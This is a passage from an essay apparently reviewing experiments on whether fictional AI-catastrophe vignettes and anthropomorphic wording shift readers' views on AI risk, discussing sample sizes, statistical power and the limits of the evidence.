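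Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the effects of the four texts didn't differ significantly. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant complained that the text they had read contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

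Field had 111 participants, but only 87 got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, two texts would have to differ by about 0.85 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than any of the policy effects in the As-If Machine experiments. The texts also differed in author, subject and argument, so even a clear difference in their effects wouldn't have shown that the story form was responsible.

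Hou and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately from content, though with articles rather than stories. In the main part of their experiment, 718 people read packets of neutral articles about AI. Half of the packets described AI systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and the other half made the same points without such language. The two versions had similar effects on readers' answers to nearly every question. Catastrophe stories often describe an AI as wanting things, and this result suggests that such wording has little effect on opinions by itself, at least after one reading.

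Critics have not proven that vignettes persuade readers more than the evidence justifies. Showing that readers changed their opinions isn't enough, because someone who learns of a route to catastrophe she hadn't considered has a good reason to raise her estimate. Critics need to show that readers raised their estimates more than the new information justified. Ward's study offers weak evidence of this, since a single victim raised concern more than statistics about many did, but the difference was tiny and the study measured concern rather than estimates of likelihood.

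The evidence also gives authors little reason to hope that a story will change many people's minds. Most of the measured effects are small, and the fixed vignettes barely changed policy views. But these are averages, mostly for members of the public who read something once. We can't infer from the experiments what happens when a vice-president reads *AI 2027*, or when someone hears similar stories every week for a year.
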